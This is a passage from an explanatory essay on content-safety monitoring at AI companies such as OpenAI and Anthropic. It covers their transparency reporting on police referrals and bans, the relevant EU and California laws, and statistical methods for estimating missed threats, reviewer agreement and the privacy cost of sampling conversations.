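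The post links to news reports of two police referrals. One is the Brazilian farmer's case, and the other, as Rijo noted, is a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Two cases that the company chose itself can show that referrals are sometimes useful, but not how often. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) noted that the post also doesn't give the number of accounts banned or paused over violence, or define the "warning signs" that make ChatGPT more cautious.

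OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report covering July to December 2026 and plans to update it every six months. The report will explain how the company trains its systems to detect and investigate dangers, with anonymised examples and "relevant data" selected by OpenAI. It would be far more useful if it included numbers, even approximate ones, for each stage of the process.

OpenAI publishes more about child sexual abuse and government requests. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children between January and June 2026, about 69% more than the 75,027 that WIRED gave for the first half of 2025. Abuse may not have risen by the same amount. OpenAI explains that it may send several reports about one user or file, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports. Better detection or more users would also increase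 the total.

Authorities sent OpenAI 794 requests for user data in the same six months of 2026, compared with 309 in the previous six. Only 28 of the 794 were emergency requests, so OpenAI seems to contact the police about violence far more often than the police send it emergency requests. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI also reported granting 62 of 75 requests for the content of conversations, but only one of 10 emergency requests. It could easily publish a similar breakdown for its own police referrals.

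OpenAI's most detailed figures on moderation may be the ones European law requires. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read the accompanying spreadsheets, which count the company's actions in the EU by type of violation, method of detection and penalty. An error rate calculated from these totals could be badly wrong because of how OpenAI counts. It counts a warning as a suspension of service, so the number of "suspensions" includes users who never lost access. If it removes a file and closes the account, it counts two actions for one piece of content.

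Anthropic publishes more about mistakes, through its counts of appeals and reversed bans. But these figures combine very different offences, so they don't show how often reviewers misjudged a threat. OpenAI's general moderation page describes its appeals process but gives no totals, and says only that the company "may" reassess a decision.

Outsiders who want to test these systems usually have to pretend to be users. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) repeats a non-profit's claim that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all of the simulated crises involving children. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests had a similar result. Such tests can reveal missing alerts that wouldn't be visible in company totals, but they can't show why the alerts never arrived.

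### What the law requires

Three laws are especially relevant, but none requires a company to publish the full path from flag to outcome.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation, and excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and publish its details. As enacted, the law also requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. Each report must include the number of times the operator directed users to a crisis service in the previous year, and the operator's procedures for detecting suicidal thoughts.

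This will help the public compare companies' procedures, but the required count has the same weakness as OpenAI's total for police referrals. A company that directs 100,000 users to a helpline may have identified nearly every user at risk or missed most of them. The law doesn't require operators to report missed cases, false alarms or what reviewers decided.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring many online services to publish regular reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which brings stricter duties. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), OpenAI has until the end of December to comply.

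Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) describes OpenAI's new duties under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI must assess the risks its service poses to the public every year, and again before it adds features that could have a critical effect on those risks. They include risks to children, public security, mental health and fundamental rights, so an assessment could cover both missed threats and needless police visits. OpenAI must also give approved researchers access to data, subject to protections for privacy and trade secrets, and undergo yearly independent audits. Services have three months to publish an audit report after receiving it, so the first one on ChatGPT may not appear until early 2028.

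The Act requires very large platforms to break down the accuracy of their automated moderation by official EU language, but this provision doesn't mention search engines, which is how ChatGPT is classified. That is unfortunate, because some monitors perform much worse outside English, and this breakdown would have been one of the most useful figures for OpenAI to publish. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission's supervision to settle many open questions over the coming months.

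The Act may also affect police referrals directly. It requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to alert the authorities promptly if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. How this applies to private chatbot conversations is untested.

The EU's AI Act has the clearest rules on human oversight, but they apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. People who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias in their own decisions, and override or stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists.

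The list includes systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits, so it would probably cover tools like Rotterdam's and Amsterdam's. It doesn't include a company's monitoring of its own chatbot, except perhaps when the company does it on behalf of the police. Welfare offices in the EU will therefore have to guard against automation bias when they check claims, but a reviewer at an AI company can report someone to the police without that safeguard.

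### What Allegheny and the AI companies have made public

| | Allegheny County | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for decisions | Score thresholds, age limits and the model's variables | General criteria for police referrals, without numerical thresholds |
| What reviewers decide | Share of reports investigated in each score category | OpenAI: a total for police referrals. Anthropic: total bans, including automated ones |
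| What happens afterwards | Services and removals by score; hospital injuries | Reversed bans at Anthropic; two news stories about police referrals at OpenAI |
| Errors | Accuracy for removal, and a disclosed software fault | Anthropic: appeals and reversals. OpenAI: EU moderation reports, but no error rate for police referrals |
| Outside evaluation | Two paid evaluations, and studies by academics and the ACLU using county data | Tests with simulated users; EU audits and researcher access still to come for ChatGPT |
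| What affected people can see | Families know about an investigation but can't see the score | Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI doesn't promise to tell them about a police referral it initiates |

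## How to measure missed cases and the quality of review

A company can estimate its monitor's precision from the flagged conversations that reviewers already read. To measure recall, someone has to look for threats among the conversations the monitor did not flag, where they are extremely rare. Reviewers need separate tests, because a team can finish its queue on time and still judge badly.

### What a clean sample proves

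The obvious way to look for missed cases is to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. If a share p of unflagged conversations were threats, the chance of finding none in a sample of n would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if the sample contains no threats, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

With 3,000 clean conversations, the bound is 1 in 1,000, which still allows up to a million missed threats among a billion unflagged conversations. Lowering that to 1,000 missed threats would take 3 million clean conversations, or 150,000 hours of reading at three minutes each.

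For planned violence, a clean sample of this size provides almost no evidence that the monitor catches real threats. In the earlier example, 10 conversations in a million contain a real threat. Even if the company switched the monitor off and missed all 10, a random sample of 3,000 would contain none of them 97% of the time.

A company can also mislead itself by repeating the test until it passes. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) discusses document searches in which a team samples the unread documents, retrains its model if it finds a relevant one, and samples again until it finds none. Each new sample gives the team another chance to stop because of luck. If the true miss rate stayed at 1 in 1,000, each sample of 3,000 would have a 5% chance of containing no missed cases, but a company that drew ten samples would have a 40% chance of getting at least one such sample.

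Finding a few misses in a sample can still leave recall uncertain. In *TensorBound* (2026), a study of software bugs, people checked 600 of the 6,729 reports that the first filter had excluded. They found four that it should have kept, which implies about 45 among all the excluded reports. The filter had correctly kept 264, so its estimated recall was 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 95%.

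### Sampling more heavily below the threshold

Missed threats are probably more common among conversations that scored just below the threshold. Stratified sampling therefore divides the unflagged conversations into score bands, and reviewers read a larger share of the bands near the threshold. Each miss they find then counts for the number of conversations it represents. In the invented example below, reviewers read 3,000 conversations out of a billion.

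| Score band | Unflagged conversations | Read | Misses found | Estimated misses | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1 million | 2,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 120 to 3,600 |
| Middle | 99 million | 500 | 0 | 0 | Up to 594,000 |
| Lowest | 900 million | 500 | 0 | 0 | Up to 5.4 million |

Each conversation read in the top band represents 500, so finding two misses there gives an estimate of 1,000. A simple random sample of 3,000 would have included only about three conversations from that band and would almost certainly have found no misses.

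Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated that estimating a miss rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 random samples. On six Reddit forums, where the personal attacks they looked for were much more common, sampling separately from bands of classifier scores reduced the number of comments people had to read by 15% to 42%. Wei and colleagues recommend a small pilot sample in each band to learn where more reading would help. A poor classifier doesn't bias the estimate, because people make the final judgement and the weights correct for the uneven sampling.

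Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses a similar method every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reported that using risk scores to choose the sample raised the share of violating items in it by 6 to 11 times.

The table also shows the method's main weakness. The company read only 500 conversations in the lowest band, so it can't rule out 5.4 million misses there, whereas the upper limit from a simple random sample is one million. The estimate of 1,000 is useful only if low-scoring conversations are safe. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, sampled heavily between scores of 0.30 and 0.95 and drew only 25 reports from below 0.30. Even if the model had classified all 25 correctly, its error rate in that band could have been above 10%.

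Some threats will score low because the monitor misses their meaning. *Beyond Simulations* describes a user of the mental-health chatbot Ash who had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency. When the user later wrote only in code, the safety classifier did not trigger. A human reader who saw only the later messages would probably miss the meaning too.

A second model can help find such cases if it makes different mistakes. The Ash researchers had a language model judge each conversation four times, and their later procedure sent a conversation to clinicians only if the model flagged it at least three times. In an earlier batch, the model had flagged 318 conversations only once or twice. Clinicians checked those that the safety classifier had not already detected, and found none in which a user at risk had gone without crisis resources. By the statistical rule of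 three, the 95% upper confidence limit for the failure rate in that group is about 0.94%. In a separate random sample of 600 conversations, the model caught all six that clinicians considered risky, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 54% to 100%.

People who check the sample also make mistakes, and low base rates affect their results as much as the monitor's. The imaginary monitor misses only one threat per million conversations, so a reader with a false positive rate of 0.1% would record about 1,000 false misses for every real one. Experts should therefore recheck every apparent miss. Dobi and colleagues also use a standard correction:

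true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here f is the reader's false positive rate and r is the reader's recall. The correction works poorly when f is almost as large as the measured rate, because a small error in f can then change the corrected rate by a large factor.

### Independent double review

To test reviewers' consistency, a company can have two of them judge the same conversations without seeing each other's verdicts. Their raw rate of agreement is misleading when nearly every case is harmless, because two people who dismiss almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

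kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers judge 1,000 flagged conversations. Both uphold the flag on 40, both dismiss it on 900, and each upholds 30 that the other dismisses. They agree on 94%. Since each upholds 7% and dismisses 93%, they would agree by chance on (0.07 × 0.07) + (0.93 × 0.93), or about 87%. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54, a much weaker result than 94% agreement suggests.

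The clinicians who checked Ash's conversations agreed on 332 of 343, or 97%. They confirmed a risk in about 23% of cases, so they would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.9.

Kappa can fall when real threats are rare, even if reviewers are just as accurate. For example, two reviewers might each uphold 80% of real threats and 5% of false alarms, and make mistakes independently. If half the queue is real, they agree 79% of the time and kappa is 0.58. If the queue contains 9 real threats among 1,009 flags, they agree 90% of the time but kappa is only 0.09. A company can't compare kappas from two queues without knowing how common real threats are in each.

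Neither figure measures accuracy, because reviewers can agree and both be wrong. For example, two reviewers who dismiss anything the user calls a screenplay will both dismiss a real plan disguised as one.

### Known test cases in the queue

A company can measure reviewers' accuracy by secretly adding conversations with known answers to their queue. These should include confirmed threats and harmless conversations that resemble threats. If reviewers uphold the flags on 40 of 50 planted threats, their estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The share of planted harmless conversations whose flags they uphold is their estimated false positive rate.

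Pinterest tests its automated labeller on a "gold set" of cases that its own experts have labelled. Dobi and colleagues say the company starts using a new measurement only if the labeller's errors stay within set limits, and that it repeats the test later to see whether performance has changed.

Planted cases can make reviewers look better than they are. Test writers tend to produce clear examples, and reviewers may learn to recognise their style. Adding 50 threats to the imaginary queue of 1,009 would also raise the share of threats from 0.9% to 5.6%. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so the test would understate how often reviewers normally miss threats. Planting a few cases a week for several months would be better. The company also needs a safeguard to stop planted threats from reaching the police.

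### Blind review

Blind review tests how much the monitor's output influences reviewers. For each flagged conversation, the software randomly shows or hides the flag's category or score. Suppose reviewers uphold the flag on 12% of 500 conversations labelled "planned violence" and on 7% of another 500 with that label hidden. Chance alone would not usually produce a gap that large, so the label is probably changing reviewers' decisions.

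The gap doesn't show which group of decisions is better, because the label may help reviewers notice real threats or make them suspicious of fiction. To find out, the company can also hide the label at random on its known test cases, then compare recall and false positive rates with and without it. An average can also mask opposite effects, for example if labels improve decisions about self-harm but worsen those about violence.

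Even when the score is hidden, reviewers know that the monitor flagged the conversation. *SimInter* (2026), a study of simulated interviews, avoided this problem. Three annotators judged 105 responses without seeing an automated auditor's decisions or reasons. The auditor had not flagged a third of the responses, so the annotators couldn't assume that it had found a problem. An AI company could similarly mix unflagged conversations into a review queue, though this would expose more private conversations.

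### Testing whether a score helps

Blind review of single cases measures a reviewer's immediate reaction. To learn whether a score improves the whole process, a company can randomize which reviewers or cases get the score, as the Larimer County trial did. It should assign whole accounts rather than single conversations, so that each user stays in one group. Reviewers who see scores on half their cases may apply what they learn to the other half, which would make the score's effect look smaller. Randomizing by reviewer avoids this but requires a large team.

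The company could also stagger access, giving teams the score in a random order over several months. It would then compare teams that have the score with teams still waiting for it during the same weeks. The order has to be random because comparing groups that differ in other ways can give misleading results, as it did with the morning and afternoon sessions in the western county.

These trials have to be large because real threats are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reviewers' recall from 80% to 90%, a company would need about 200 real threats in each group. If 9 of every 1,009 flags are real threats, each group would need about 22,000 flags, and experts would have to establish which ones were real. Known test cases are less realistic but a more practical way to detect such a change.

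Withholding a score is ethical if nobody yet knows whether it helps and reviewers can still see all the evidence they would normally use. Staggering access to the score is easiest to justify when the company can't train every team at once, since some would have to wait anyway. It would be wrong to hide a flag if that means nobody reads a suspected threat, or to keep withholding a score after good evidence shows that it prevents serious mistakes. To learn whether reviewing more conversations would help, a company can randomly select some from just below the threshold for review, without taking protection away from anyone.

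Quality checks need testing too. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5% to 10% of draft decisions for quality review, but a study cited in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often cases later came back on appeal.

### Why override rates and appeals say little

A low override rate can mean that the monitor is accurate or that reviewers defer to it too readily. Suppose reviewers at each of two companies dismiss 50 of 1,000 flags, an override rate of 5%. At the first company, those 50 are the only false flags. At the second, 500 flags are false and the reviewers uphold 450 of them.

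High override rates are just as ambiguous. In the imaginary queue, a perfect reviewer would dismiss 1,000 of 1,009 flags, or 99.1%. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would have an override rate of 100% and miss all nine threats, but the difference in rates would be invisible on most dashboards. An override rate is informative only when the company also knows which flags were wrong, as it does for planted cases.

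Successful appeals have a more limited use, which is to disprove a company's claim about its accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues at Meta show that this works even though the people who appeal aren't typical. A company must have made at least as many wrongful decisions as it justifiably reversed. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans and reversed 42,000. If it had promised beforehand that at least 99.9% of those bans would be correct, that would have allowed at most 11,400 mistakes. The reversals would disprove the promise unless about 73% or more of them were unjustified or were of bans from an earlier period.

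The method can't show that a company met its target, because the company could reduce reversals by granting fewer appeals, without making fewer mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose accuracy figures but not to set a target in advance, so there is often none to test.

Reports from outsiders can set a similar upper limit on recall. If a company catches 70 real threats in a month and police or users later alert it to 30 that it missed, its recall is at most 70%. This method involves no further loss of privacy beyond the reported conversations. But few people see someone else's chats with an AI, so true recall could be far lower.

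### The privacy cost

Nearly everyone whose conversation appears in a random sample has done nothing to justify a stranger reading it. The sample may include medical questions, legal problems and confessions users have made to nobody else. With stratified sampling, reviewers can read less for the same precision near the threshold, but the conversations they read are more likely to be about distress or violence, and so are often more sensitive.

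Analysing conversations in groups is a partial remedy. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic tool that summarises conversations and groups similar ones. Anthropic had a model rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then looked for groups where the ratings disagreed with its safety classifiers. Anthropic found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. This is a good way to find kinds of cases that classifiers regularly miss, provided the rating model doesn't miss them too. But the tool only finds patterns across many conversations, so it would not reveal one person planning an attack.

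The privacy protection is also incomplete. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it drops the minimum group size and can trace results back to accounts, though only a few authorised staff can see these results. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that summaries from a system like Clio can leak private details even with its usual protections.

Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a stricter system that combines secure hardware with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the results barely depend on any one person's data. The guarantee is useful for estimating how common something is, but it also prevents the results from identifying an individual missed threat.

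Outside auditors face the same conflict. In 2026, three research groups used Anthropic's tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study roughly 250,000 conversations each without reading any of them. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* (2026) reports that badly worded questions sometimes produced misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could check the underlying text. An auditor looking for missed threats would need to read at least a small sample of real conversations.

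A company could reduce the intrusion by removing names before people read the sample, limiting who has access and deleting the copies afterwards. It should also decide in advance what to do if a reader finds a violation or a sign that someone is in danger. Pinterest uses its measurement labels only for statistics, never to penalise users. An AI company could adopt the same rule for ordinary violations, make an exception for imminent danger to life, and tell users about the rule and the exception.
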